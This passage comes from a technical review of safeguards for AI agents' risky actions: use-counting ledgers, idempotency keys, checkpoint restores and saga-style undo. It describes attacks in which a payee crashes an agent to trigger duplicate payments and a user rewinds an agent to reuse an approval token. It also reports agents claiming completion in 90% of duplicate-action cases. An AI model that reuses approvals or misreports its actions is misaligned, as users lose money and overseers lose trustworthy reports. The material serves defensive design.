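CapLease keeps its records in a database called a ledger. Each permitted use moves through three states, Issued, Prepared and Committed. For the $500 payment, this works as follows:

1. The issuer creates a record of the approval, with one use in the Issued state. The database allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation, so a repeated request returns the existing record.
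2. When the agent makes the call, the gateway changes the use from Issued to Prepared in a single step. If two agents try at the same moment, only one succeeds.
3. The ledger computes an idempotency key by hashing the record's number, the number of the use and the name of the tool.
4. The gateway sends the payment to the bank with this key.
5. The bank returns a receipt that contains the key. The ledger checks it and changes the use to Committed.

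Revocation goes through the same ledger. The operator can prevent the payment by revoking the approval before step 2, but revoking it later doesn't stop the payment.

The agent or the gateway can crash at any point in this sequence:

| When the crash happens | State in the ledger | At the bank | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 2 | Issued | No payment | Starts the payment as normal |
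| After step 2, before the bank gets the request | Prepared | No payment | Sends the request with the same key, and the bank pays |
| After the bank pays, before the receipt arrives | Prepared | Paid | Sends the request with the same key, and the bank returns the first receipt |
| After step 5 | Committed | Paid | Nothing |

The two middle rows show why the limit on effects depends on the bank. The ledger contains the same entry in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the bank has paid. Sending the request again is safe only if the bank recognises the key. If the bank ignores keys, retrying pays the bill twice if the bank has already paid, and giving up leaves it unpaid if the bank hasn't. Xu and colleagues tested a provider that ignored keys and got duplicates. CapLease can still limit issued and admitted uses with such a provider, but not payments.

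When an agent delegates part of a task, the ledger also deducts the sub-agent's share from the original budget, so the two agents can't both spend it. Prakash's tokens relied on other software to keep the running total, so ten $1 tokens could pass under a $5 approval. *Provable Authority* describes a similar ledger for payments. In its example, the ledger reserves $3,800 for an invoice before the gateway issues a one-time credential, and it handles competing requests one at a time.

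### How often agents ask twice

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat a request when they don't know what happened to the first one. They gave models from three families 282 risky actions, such as payments and deletions, and tested each action with four kinds of uncertainty about the outcome. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs.

| What happened after the first request | Runs in which the agent made an equivalent request again |
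|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24% |
| All runs | 39.8% |

The rate was between 36% and 44% for each model family. An issuer that tracked only token identifiers signed a new token for all 4,036 repeated requests.

Something went wrong in every run, so the 39.8% isn't the share of ordinary payments that agents repeat. The average also weights the four kinds of trouble equally, and real systems will have a different mix. If one payment in a thousand loses its confirmation and the agent asks again in 58% of those cases, about six payments in 10,000 lead to a repeated request.

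Newer models do much better in the $500 case if they can check what happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 tests with simulated services, most of which let the agent look up earlier actions. Six frontier models were told to do everything exactly once. When a confirmation was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

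Checking for an existing payment before retrying doesn't help if the original request is still on its way. The agent finds no payment and sends a second request, and then both arrive. The frontier models caused duplicates in 56% of these cases. When the network delivered the same request twice without reporting an error, the figure was 74%.

To stop that last kind of duplicate, the provider has to recognise an idempotency key. A ledger at the gateway would not stop it, because the copy appears after the gateway has admitted the call. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted an idempotency key, the share of tests with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates are a good reason to let the ledger choose the key. After a delayed request, agents that reused the original key never caused a duplicate, but 68% of retries caused one when the first attempt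 had no key. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and the action was duplicated both times.

The agents' reports were also unreliable. In 90% of the tests with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A user who relied on that report would have no reason to check the bank statement, so the count of how often an approval was used has to come from a source other than the agent.

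### Whether the token format matters

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with several other designs on 282 workflows. Each workflow contained an action that nobody had authorised, a change to the details of an approved action, a repeat under a new token and a second use of the old token. The table gives the share of each that got through.

| System | Unauthorised action | Changed details | Repeat under a new token | Second use of the same token |
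|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Check of authority only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count of uses only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Check of authority plus CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

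Progent, PACT and AIRGuard decide whether an agent should be allowed to make a call. They were not designed to count calls, so their 100% figures reflect a gap in coverage rather than a fault. The version that only counts calls has the opposite gap, because it would allow one payment to a fraudster and block only the repeats.

The test is probably too harsh on SUDP, the design in which the user approves each operation with a passkey. Xu and colleagues let their version issue a new permission under the first confirmation. In the design Yu and colleagues published, a new permission for a payment needs a new passkey approval, so the user would at least see the second request for $500. The user might still approve it, because the agent would be saying that the first payment had failed.

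The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. CapLease gives the caller a signed document that describes the approval. Server Ledger keeps the same records and follows the same steps, but gives the caller only a reference to look up. Both did equally well in every test of repeated use, so the protection comes from the record, not the token's format. A company that already has a reliable database can add the count there without adopting a new kind of token. The signed document is still useful because other software can read an approval's limits without access to the ledger.

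Both designs also withstood deliberate disruption. The team tried to use one approval eight times simultaneously, and attempted revocation and use at the same time, 50 times for each action. In a separate test of CapLease, it killed and restarted the software at 12 different points in the process, over 12,000 runs. No used approval became usable again, and with a provider that honoured keys, no action happened twice. A further 7,896 cases tested budgets of one, two, five and ten, and none went over budget. CapLease also let every legitimate user use the full budget, so it didn't get these results by refusing everything.

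These results are numerous but not very surprising, because databases have long been able to reject a second record with the same identifier and to let only one of two competing changes succeed. The tests mainly confirm that Xu and colleagues used those features correctly.

Agents don't always cope well with a refusal, even a correct one. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely finished the legitimate work in 9 when refusals came without structured feedback, 37 when refusals included it, and 55 when agents used the stated reason to plan again.

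### Wrong labels and unrecognised repeats

CapLease protects only the actions that its operator has marked as risky, and it trusts the description of each tool. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when that information is wrong, using 9,584 cases:

| Error | Cases with an unsafe result |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A tool that changes something has the label "read-only" | 97.1% |
| The system treats outside text as the user's own instruction | 94.1% |
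| The operator left out one of the organisation's rules | 1.5% |

A signature on the tool's description shows that nobody has altered the description since the author signed it. It doesn't help with the first error, because the author may have been wrong. Somebody has to check the labels when a tool is added and whenever it changes.

The ledger also has to match requests that are worded differently but would do the same thing. One request might give the amount as "500" and another as "500.00", or one might name the supplier and another give its account number. The team tested 324 pairs of equivalent requests across 27 risky tools. A general method missed 13.9% of the pairs (about 45), and rules written for each tool cut this to 0.9% (three pairs).

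The opposite mistake would be to block a legitimate payment as a repeat. This didn't happen in 324 pairs of requests with different effects, though a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of almost 1%. Somebody also has to write the tool-specific rules. This is manageable for an operator with 27 risky tools, but it would be much harder for an agent that picks its tools from the thousands in public repositories. CapLease refuses a request if it can't identify the action, so missing rules would at least lead to refusals rather than extra payments.

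### When a checkpoint brings a used approval back

Agent software often saves checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state from which it can restart after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's state but doesn't undo its actions in other systems. If the software saved the checkpoint just before the $500 payment, the restarted agent still has the approval but no record of having used it.

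In ordinary programs, idempotency keys deal with this fairly well, because the restarted program sends the same request with the same key. Zheng, Yang and colleagues explain in *ACRFence* (2026) why this fails with AI agents. A language model writes each request afresh, and may write it differently even at its most predictable setting. If the model also makes up the payment's reference number, the bank receives a new number and treats the request as a new payment.

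A dishonest payee could exploit this. In the team's example, an agent pays $500 to Bob and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed answer that crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays Bob again under a new reference number. Bob can repeat this, and each payment looks normal in the bank's records.

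Zheng and colleagues tested this using Claude Code with the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All ten runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten runs without a restore.

The second attack reuses a single-use token. An employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent receives the token and deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The old token worked in both of the team's attempts when the server checked only its signature, but the server rejected used tokens when it kept a record of them.

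A token tied to the first customer's name would also have stopped the second deletion. But tying a token to the details of an action would not stop a rewound agent from repeating the same action, such as paying Bob the same $500 again, so the system still needs to record how often each token has been used.

The samples are small. Ten duplicates in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, and two successful reuses give almost no information about frequency. But the second result needs little statistical support, since a server that keeps no record of use cannot detect that a token has already been used. The team also found complaints about repeated or stale tool actions in all 12 agent frameworks it surveyed, and none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

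ACRFence is a proposed fix that the team has not built. It would log every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a second AI model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same thing as a logged one, the agent would get the old result without the call taking effect again. If they differed, the agent would have to declare that it was deliberately starting a new branch. The second model could make mistakes, or an attacker could fool it, and nobody knows yet how often. CapLease avoids part of the problem because its ledger computes the key, so a restarted agent that makes an equivalent request gets the same key as before.

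Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied restored checkpoints on a larger scale in *Safe to Resume?*, with 1,735 runs across five systems. They also got an agent built with LangGraph to pay twice under one approval. The agent made the payment and checked the receipt in the same step, and LangGraph saved its state only at the end of the step, so a failure during the receipt check left no record of the payment in the saved state. They found no general mechanism in existing systems for tying outside effects to checkpoints. Researchers have paid little attention to the subject so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll an agent back.

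### What a correct restart has to guarantee

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out six properties that software should have when it restarts a task, and tests five agent frameworks against them.

| Property | What it requires | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The task continues from its last saved state | CrewAI went back to the initial values |
| Effect exactly-once | A completed outside action doesn't happen again | LangGraph repeated a completed and saved step after a crash |
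| Fork determinism | A deliberate second branch follows its own answer | LangGraph gave a "no" branch the result of an earlier "yes" |
| Checkpoint validity | The software refuses to save a damaged state | LangGraph saved one without a warning |
| Consume-once | One approval lets the task continue only once | LangGraph accepted the same approval from several processes |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved state always leads to the same decision about what to repeat | No failure found |

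The CrewAI case shows why the count of uses should be kept outside the agent's own state. A flow ran one step, crashed in the next and restarted. CrewAI then ran the first step again, contrary to its documentation. It also went back to the initial values, so the final total was correct. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's records showed one charge.

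Two of the six properties can conflict. A second answer to the same approval request may be an accidental repeat, which the software should ignore, or a deliberate attempt to try another branch, which the software should carry out. Khan proves that no software can always handle both cases correctly if the two messages look the same. The message therefore has to include a marker that distinguishes a retry from a new branch.

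The consume-once failure is the most relevant to approvals. Khan had several processes answer one waiting approval at about the same time. With 16 processes, the approved action ran 16 times, in all ten repetitions and on both databases tested. In practice, a request is unlikely to get 16 answers, but it could easily get two if a user clicks twice or a web server resends a message.

This happened because LangGraph recorded the approval as used only after the approved step had finished. Until then, the approval remained open to any further answer. When the step took two seconds, four answers spread over as much as a second were all accepted. A slow payment service would therefore make duplicates more likely.

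Khan's first repair checked for earlier use when LangGraph saved the answer, so it rejected the second process only after that process had carried out its action. The working version makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before the action starts, and the database accepts only one claim. The action then ran once in each of the ten repetitions, and the same held when the two processes were on different machines. CapLease's Prepared state serves the same purpose.

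The repair is off by default because, in LangGraph, looking at a waiting task would also claim its approval. DBOS, an alternative built for tasks that must survive crashes, passed all of Khan's tests but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an answer. The extra time probably matters little compared with the time a person takes to read and approve a request.

### What a shared record costs

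A gateway that checks signatures can work alone, even while the issuer is offline. It loses much of that independence if it also counts uses, because it must then consult the ledger before each protected action. If the ledger is down, the gateway must either refuse payments or stop counting them.

Recording each use takes little extra time or computing power. CapLease took 0.92 milliseconds on average for the whole sequence of states and handled 4,650 operations a second. Most calls only read something and don't need a count. If ten thousand agents each made two calls a second and one call in ten needed a count, a single ledger would have to handle 2,000 operations a second, less than half of CapLease's rate.

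The harder problem arises when a network fault splits the system in two. Suppose an approval has one use left and there is a gateway on each side of the fault. Neither gateway can check whether the other has just allowed that use. If both may allow it, the agent can pay twice, so at least one has to refuse. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that the only way to keep working on both sides is to divide the budget beforehand. For example, twenty permitted uses could be split equally among five agents. An agent that needs six then has to stop after four, even if another agent has used none. A single $500 payment can't be divided this way, so only one side can make it.

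Agents can also overspend a divided budget if one of them seems to have failed. Suppose a user permits two paid calls, and a coordinating agent gives one each to agents A and B. B makes its call. A sends its call but gets no answer, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives its share to B. B makes a second call, and then A's original call goes through, so the user pays for three calls instead of two. Idempotency keys don't prevent this, because the three calls are different and have different keys.

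Zhu and Wang's ledger therefore keeps every unit of the budget in one of six places:

```
available + in transit + reserved + quarantined
          + committed + forfeited = issued
```

A's unit would go into quarantine when A sends its call, and would become available again only with proof that the call didn't happen and no longer can. If no proof ever arrives, the ledger writes the unit off, and the user loses part of the budget without knowing whether the call happened. That is a reasonable tradeoff for payments, but an agent on an unreliable network could run out of budget with much of its work undone. CapLease has no comparable way to divide a budget among agents that lose contact with one another.

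The record also has to outlast the tokens. A gateway can delete a token's identifier once the token expires, but if the ledger deletes an approval while its confirmation is still valid, the count restarts from zero. Keeping the records takes little storage. A company with 1,000 approvals an hour that keeps each record for 30 days would have 720,000 records.

Restoring the ledger from a backup is more dangerous. CapLease's guarantees hold only if the ledger never goes back to an earlier state, but real systems sometimes do. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores companies' secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a backup. A company that restores last night's backup of its ledger loses the record of every use since then, and each of those approvals becomes usable again if it is still valid.

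Idempotency keys would catch some of the resulting duplicates. If the backup contains the approval's record, CapLease computes the same key as before, and a bank that still has the key on record won't pay again. An approval given after the backup has no record, so a repeated request would create a record with a new number and key, and the bank would pay twice. After a restore, the safest course is to cancel every approval that was open at the time of the backup or given since, and to ask users to reapprove any payments that the bank's records show as unpaid.

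## The case for undoing completed steps after a failure

Counting token uses keeps an agent from paying twice, but it doesn't help when a permitted task stops halfway. Suppose a user approves a trip, and the agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't find a rental car. Every token was valid and the gateway correctly allowed each call, yet the user now has two bookings for a trip that doesn't work without a car. Supporters of undo argue that a safe system must also reverse the completed steps, in this case by cancelling both bookings.

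Other safeguards can cause the same problem. A token may expire just after the hotel booking, or an operator may revoke it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that even a correct refusal is a failure of the whole system if it leaves the user stranded.

Retrying is often not enough to recover from a failure. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, interrupted agents partway through changes such as a database migration. Among runs in which the agent could do the same task without a fault, agents that simply retried never recovered, with or without idempotency keys. Agents that first checked the system's state recovered in 26% of cases, but all of these successes came from one of the four tasks. In another task, the interrupted operation left a lock file that the agents had no way to clear. An agent therefore needs a way to repair the damage as well as a way to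 see it. Sah and colleagues did not test sagas, which undo completed steps, because the tools had no registered reverse actions. Their results therefore show a need for undo but not how well it works.

### Why one database transaction can't cover the trip

Transactions have long solved this problem within a single database. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until the transaction finishes, the database hides the changes from other users and locks the affected records so that nobody else can alter them.

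The trip involves an airline, a hotel and a car company, each with its own database, and perhaps a mail server that sends the itinerary. A standard called XA lets several databases join one distributed transaction. Each database confirms that it can commit, then keeps its records locked until a coordinator tells all of them to commit or cancel. The airline would have to keep its records locked while an outside agent compared rental cars. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, don't expect outside services to support this soon, because the locks would slow down their other customers. Locks also don't help with the mail server, because it can't take back an itinerary that somebody has read.

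Stonebraker and colleagues measured the cost of long locks in a simulated bicycle shop. They compared one transaction for the whole order with a saga, which commits each step separately:

| Conditions | Saga, orders per second | One transaction, orders per second |
|---|---|---|
| One order at a time | 24.0 | 43.7 |
| 50 at a time, mostly for a few popular models | 67.1 | 24.8 |
| 20 at a time, with a payment step that takes an extra second | 15.9 | 2.0 |

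The single transaction is faster when nobody else is waiting, because it commits once instead of four times. But with the slow payment step, 90% of saga orders finished within 1.1 seconds, compared with 24.6 seconds for the single transaction. An agent can spend more than a second choosing its next step and may wait hours for a user's approval, so holding locks for that long would be even less suitable.

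### How a saga works

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) presents a method for handling long database jobs that delay shorter ones. A saga splits the long job into smaller transactions, and other work can run between them. The database guarantees that either every transaction succeeds or compensating transactions amend the partial result.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to AI agents. They write a saga with n steps as

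```
T1, T2, ..., Tn, Cn, ..., C2, C1
```

where each T is a step and the C with the same number is its compensation. If step Tj fails, the software runs the compensations for the earlier steps, from Cj-1 back to C1.

For the trip, suppose the flight costs $600 and the hotel $400, and the hotel keeps $40 of any cancelled booking:

| Step | Action | Result | User has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Book the flight | Confirmed | $600 |
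| T2 | Book the hotel | Confirmed | $1,000 |
| T3 | Book the car | No cars left | $1,000 |
| C2 | Cancel the hotel | Refund of $360 | $640 |
| C1 | Cancel the flight | Refund of $600 | $40 |

Undoing steps in reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account and then places an order through it, the agent should cancel the order before closing the account, or it may be unable to cancel the order at all. The flight and hotel could probably be cancelled in either order.

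The saga doesn't compensate T3 because the car booking had no effect. That is clear if the car company replied that it had no cars, but much less clear if the request timed out.

### An acceptable state, but not the original one

The user ends up $40 poorer, so the saga hasn't restored the original state. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain that compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed if the action had never happened. Their example is a customer who returns goods. The sale may already have led the shop to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop needs a policy on whether to reverse those too, and whether to give the customer a refund or store credit.

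Restoring the old values can do further damage. Suppose a shop has ten bicycles. An agent reserves one, another customer reserves one, and eight are left. If the agent's task then fails and the software resets the stock to ten, it erases the other customer's reservation. The correct compensation is to add one, which gives nine.

Korth and colleagues judge a compensation by comparing the result with a hypothetical history in which everybody else acted but the agent didn't. If T is the agent's step, D is what others did afterwards and C is the compensation, a clean undo requires

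```
T, then D, then C   =   D alone
```

This holds if C exactly reverses T when nothing comes between them, and if T and D give the same result in either order. The software can then treat the sequence as D, T, C, where C cancels T. Bicycle reservations meet this condition because each one only subtracts from the stock.

Pay rises are harder to undo, as Stonebraker and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent wrongly gives a 10% rise to an employee who earns $1,000 a week, and a manager later adds $5, bringing the pay to $1,105. Undoing the rise by dividing by 1.1 gives $1,004.55, but without the agent's mistake the employee would have earned $1,005. The software has to record that the first rise was worth $100 and subtract that amount.

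Undoing a step can't reverse a decision that somebody made in the meantime. If the agent reserves the last bicycle and a customer goes to another shop, releasing the bicycle doesn't bring back the sale. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, describe an assistant that proposes meeting times from out-of-date calendars and then sends invitations. Software could roll back the proposals, but the guests would still have invitations to a time that may not suit anyone. If completed later work has used a step's output, DART reruns the whole task instead of rolling back only that step. Yang and colleagues call a full rerun safe, but here it would send a second set of invitations, and somebody would still have to cancel the first.

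Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested the same problem with files. After an agent edited a file and a colleague changed it, the software restored the copy it had saved before the agent's edit, which erased the colleague's work. A merge kept the colleague's changes if they were in a different paragraph, but the software didn't attempt one if the edits overlapped. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody else had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check against the original state would have missed the loss.

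Some losses come from giving up a place that someone else can take. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent removed a person from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. Of the 695 incidents in the paper's collection, 42 had no effective repair. The incidents come from public repositories, which mostly record cases that drew attention, so this 6% isn't the rate for ordinary agent errors.

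### Three ways to organise the undo

Sagas were easier to write for ordinary programs, because developers knew the steps in advance. Even so, Stonebraker and colleagues estimate from experience that error handling makes up 90% of such an application. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can write a compensation plan for every possible sequence. Developers have tried three approaches:

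| Approach | How it chooses what to undo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Improvisation | The model decides after the failure | It may forget a completed step |
| Advance planning, as in SagaLLM | The model pairs each step with a compensation before starting | An unexpected failure may not fit the plan |
| Replaying a log | A fixed program works through the record of completed calls | It has to know how to reverse each call |

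Improvisation needs no extra software, but the model has to remember accurately what it has done. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, a model had to replan some car journeys after a traffic alert at 1:00 pm. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport, although under the existing plan he had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that makes this kind of mistake could also forget that it has booked a hotel. The test dates from March 2025, and newer models probably make such errors less often.

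SagaLLM keeps its records outside the model. In Chang and Geng's example, the model and the user plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The software then turns the plan into five bookings, each with a compensation and a list of the other bookings it depends on. If the booking for the flight home fails, SagaLLM cancels the other four, pays any cancellation fees and replans the affected part of the trip. However, Chang and Geng's experiments tested whether models could reschedule a family dinner and the journeys to a wedding. They didn't make or cancel any bookings, so they provide little evidence about undoing real actions.

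Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, take the third approach. They want to spare the agent's model from working out how to clean up while it is also trying to finish the task. RAC attaches to existing agent software and works as follows:

1. Before each tool call, it records the call and its arguments in a log as pending. Afterwards it marks the call as completed or failed and saves any result.
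2. If a call fails and the fault looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
3. If retrying doesn't work, it asks a model to find another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, it uses the log to work out which calls finished and which of them depended on others.
5. It compensates the dependent calls first, then the ones they relied on. It takes the details it needs, such as a booking reference, from the log.
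6. It tells the agent what failed and what it has undone.

In the trip example, RAC would try the car company again, then look for another one. If no cars were available anywhere, it would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The final report also matters to other agents. Perera and colleagues describe one agent that changes a reservation and another that charges a fee for the change. If RAC has reversed the change, the second agent can see this and not charge the fee.

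RAC is only partly deterministic, although Perera and colleagues call it deterministic. It rolls back steps in an order set by fixed rules, but it uses a model to choose alternative tools and to guess any compensations that nobody has declared. It may also use a model to help decide whether an error is temporary.

### How a tool declares its compensation

The developer of an agent can list pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight" in its settings. Perera and colleagues also propose that tool providers add the information to their MCP descriptions, so that every agent can use it:

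```
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "annotations": {
    "x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"
  }
}
```

RAC checks both places for a declaration and uses a model only if it finds none. It also has to pass on the right details. For example, the cancellation tool needs the confirmation reference that the booking tool returned. If nobody has specified which details to pass on, a model has to work them out from the log.

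This annotation is RAC's own extension. Waghmare and Sufi point out that standard MCP hints can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but don't specify the action that reverses it, what the reversal costs or how long it remains possible. RAC's annotation specifies only the reverse action, so an agent can't tell from it that a flight is free to cancel for only 24 hours.

Many tools may have no compensating action to declare. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, 203 of which do more than read. They rated 49 of these 203 (24%) as reversible, 31 exactly and 18 with a small, acceptable difference. The ratings are uncertain. When one of the two checked 148 of the tools with an AI's help, 75 ratings stayed the same, and 67 of the other 73 became more severe.

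### What the tests found

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and two versions of an improvising agent built in LangGraph, one with no special instructions and one with advice and examples on recovering from failures. All four systems used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model in the main tests.

On customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM had nearly equal success rates: 97% each for airlines, 100% and 98% for shops, and 99% and 100% for telecoms. The plain agent's rates were 82%, 90% and 45%. However, handing the customer over to a person also counted as a success if the agent left no unwanted changes. In telecoms, RAC fully completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM only 2%. Perera and colleagues think RAC's recovery prompts caused this gap, so the result is better evidence for persisting after a failure than for undoing completed steps.

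They then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In P12, the agent schedules jobs on machines that break down temporarily. In P13, the breakdowns are permanent. In P14, it books separate flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it has to cancel the other two. The table gives the number of successes in three runs:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery advice | SagaLLM | RAC |
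|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12, temporary breakdowns | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| P13, permanent breakdowns | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| P14, group booking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

RAC succeeded in eight of the nine runs and SagaLLM in four. But an agent can solve P12 by retrying, and RAC recorded no compensations in its P13 runs. Only P14 clearly tests whether a system can undo completed steps, and RAC succeeded there twice and SagaLLM once.

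Three runs per task are too few to estimate reliability. Even three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate of about 37%, and the difference between two successes and one could easily be chance. The paper also gives RAC's score on one of the older planning tasks as three out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, RAC lost its advantage over the agent with recovery advice. Both succeeded in every run of P12 and P13 and failed every run of P14. The plain agent and SagaLLM also failed every run of P14. Perera and colleagues blame hallucinations for the cases in which the stronger model did worse, but the sample is too small to confirm this. Developers have released better models since, and it would be useful to know whether those models need RAC.

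The comparison with SagaLLM is also weaker because Perera and colleagues had to rebuild part of that system. The published code failed when they ran it, and they wrote to Chang and Geng but got no reply. They then added a missing stage, improved the prompts and fixed errors in the code that SagaLLM generates. They published their version so that others can check it, but Chang and Geng's own working system might have done better.

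### What recovery costs

Perera and colleagues say that RAC is at least 1.5 to 8 times better than other model-based recovery methods on complex problems, in both time and tokens. (Tokens here are the units of text that a model processes, not authorisation tokens.) The figures vary a lot by task:

| Task | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding journeys | 250,000 tokens, 646 seconds | 10,000 tokens, 15 seconds |
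| P12, temporary breakdowns | 71,000 tokens, 532 seconds | 9,000 tokens, 18 seconds |
| P14, group booking | 95,000 tokens, 173 seconds | 189,000 tokens, 74 seconds |
| Telecoms | 100,000 tokens, 32 seconds | 176,000 tokens, 58 seconds |

RAC used far fewer tokens when a task needed little or no undoing. It was faster than SagaLLM on the group booking but used twice as many tokens. It also recorded 15 compensations on that task, although three runs with two cancellations each would need only six. Its search for alternatives may have produced extra bookings that it then had to cancel.

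SagaLLM's overhead came largely from replanning. After a failure, it undid its work, made a new plan and sometimes had to undo that as well. It recorded 137 compensations on the family dinner task, while RAC recorded none. These were simulated, but if each had been a hotel cancellation with a $40 fee, the user would have paid $5,480. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on P13, SagaLLM made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before it abandoned the task.

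RAC can also undo too much, because it rolls back every completed step once retries and alternatives have failed. A traveller who can't get a car might prefer to keep the flight and hotel and take a taxi, particularly if cancelling costs more than the taxi. Perera and colleagues chose full rollback because partial rollback would be hard to add without changing the agent's code, and they leave partial rollback to future work.

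### When the compensation fails

A compensation is another call to an outside service, so it can fail like any other. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, note that a compensation needs its own permissions and may have an uncertain outcome. Korth and colleagues require a compensation to finish once it has started, since stopping halfway would leave more partial work to clean up. They were writing about databases, however, and an agent can't force a hotel to accept a cancellation.

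RAC reports a failed compensation to the user, and in its published procedure the rollback then stops. If the hotel's website is down when RAC tries to cancel the room, RAC never tries to cancel the flight, and the user keeps both bookings. It would be better to continue with any steps that don't depend on the failed one and then list what remains to be undone.

Stonebraker and colleagues' saga software handles this better. It logs each compensation like an ordinary step and retries it if it fails. After a crash, it can identify which compensations have finished and which it still has to run. Retrying helps a lot when faults are temporary. If each compensation works 99% of the time, a ten-step task has about a 90% chance of a complete undo. One retry for each failure raises this to 99.9% if the failures are independent. Compensations need idempotency keys too, because a retry could otherwise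 refund a customer twice.

Retries don't help when the obstacle is permanent. For example, a bank may refuse to reverse a transfer if the recipient has spent the money, because the reversal would overdraw the account. Stonebraker and colleagues argue that software can always reverse an electronic transfer, since it only has to add money to one account and subtract it from the other, but this assumes that the money is still there. There is little evidence on how agents cope with such failures. UndoBench lists faults during compensation among possible failures, but Sah and colleagues didn't test them.

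Undoing completed steps is harder when several agents work at once. A saga's steps are visible to others before the whole task has finished, so another agent may act on a booking that is about to be cancelled. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may then require coordination with the others. It also identifies rollback as the part of its design that current software is furthest from supporting.

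### Tools with no known compensation

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command. Nobody can "unprint" a line of text, and raising an error every time would disrupt normal use. They admit that the assumption is a simplification.

The assumption is reasonable for a tool that looks up flight times but wrong for one that emails the itinerary to a client. RAC would skip both during a rollback and might then report success, even though the client still has an itinerary for a cancelled trip. It could also skip a booking that it could have cancelled, and still report success, if the model failed to find the right tool.

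RAC could use MCP's read-only hint to separate the two cases, skipping tools marked as read-only and telling the user about any other completed call it could not reverse. This would still depend on correct labels, as CapLease does. But a missing label would lead to an unnecessary warning, whereas under RAC's present rule the user may never learn that the email went out.

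## The case for delaying irreversible actions

In the trip example, the agent could cancel the flight and the hotel, but it couldn't take back the itinerary it had emailed to a client. Supporters of delay would hold such an email until the rest of the task has succeeded. If the email is still queued when the car booking fails, the software only has to delete it. Zhu and Wang call compensation "useful but weaker than prevention" for irreversible payments, messages and disclosures.

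Many companies already delay irreversible actions in ordinary software. In a transactional outbox, a program saves an outgoing message in its database together with the change that prompted it, and a separate process sends the message later. An agent's task is harder to handle because it can involve many tools and because other agents may be changing the same records.

### How Atomix holds a confirmation email

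Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, present software that sits between an agent and its tools and sorts actions into three main classes:

| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Booking a hotel | Atomix runs it at once | The booking stands | Atomix cancels the booking |
| Bufferable | Saving a local file | Atomix stores the change privately | Atomix writes the file | Atomix discards the change |
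| Irreversible | Sending an email | Atomix holds the call | Atomix sends the email | Atomix discards the email |

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation:

1. Beforehand, a developer writes an adapter for each tool. The adapter gives the action's class, the records it touches and any method for undoing or releasing it.
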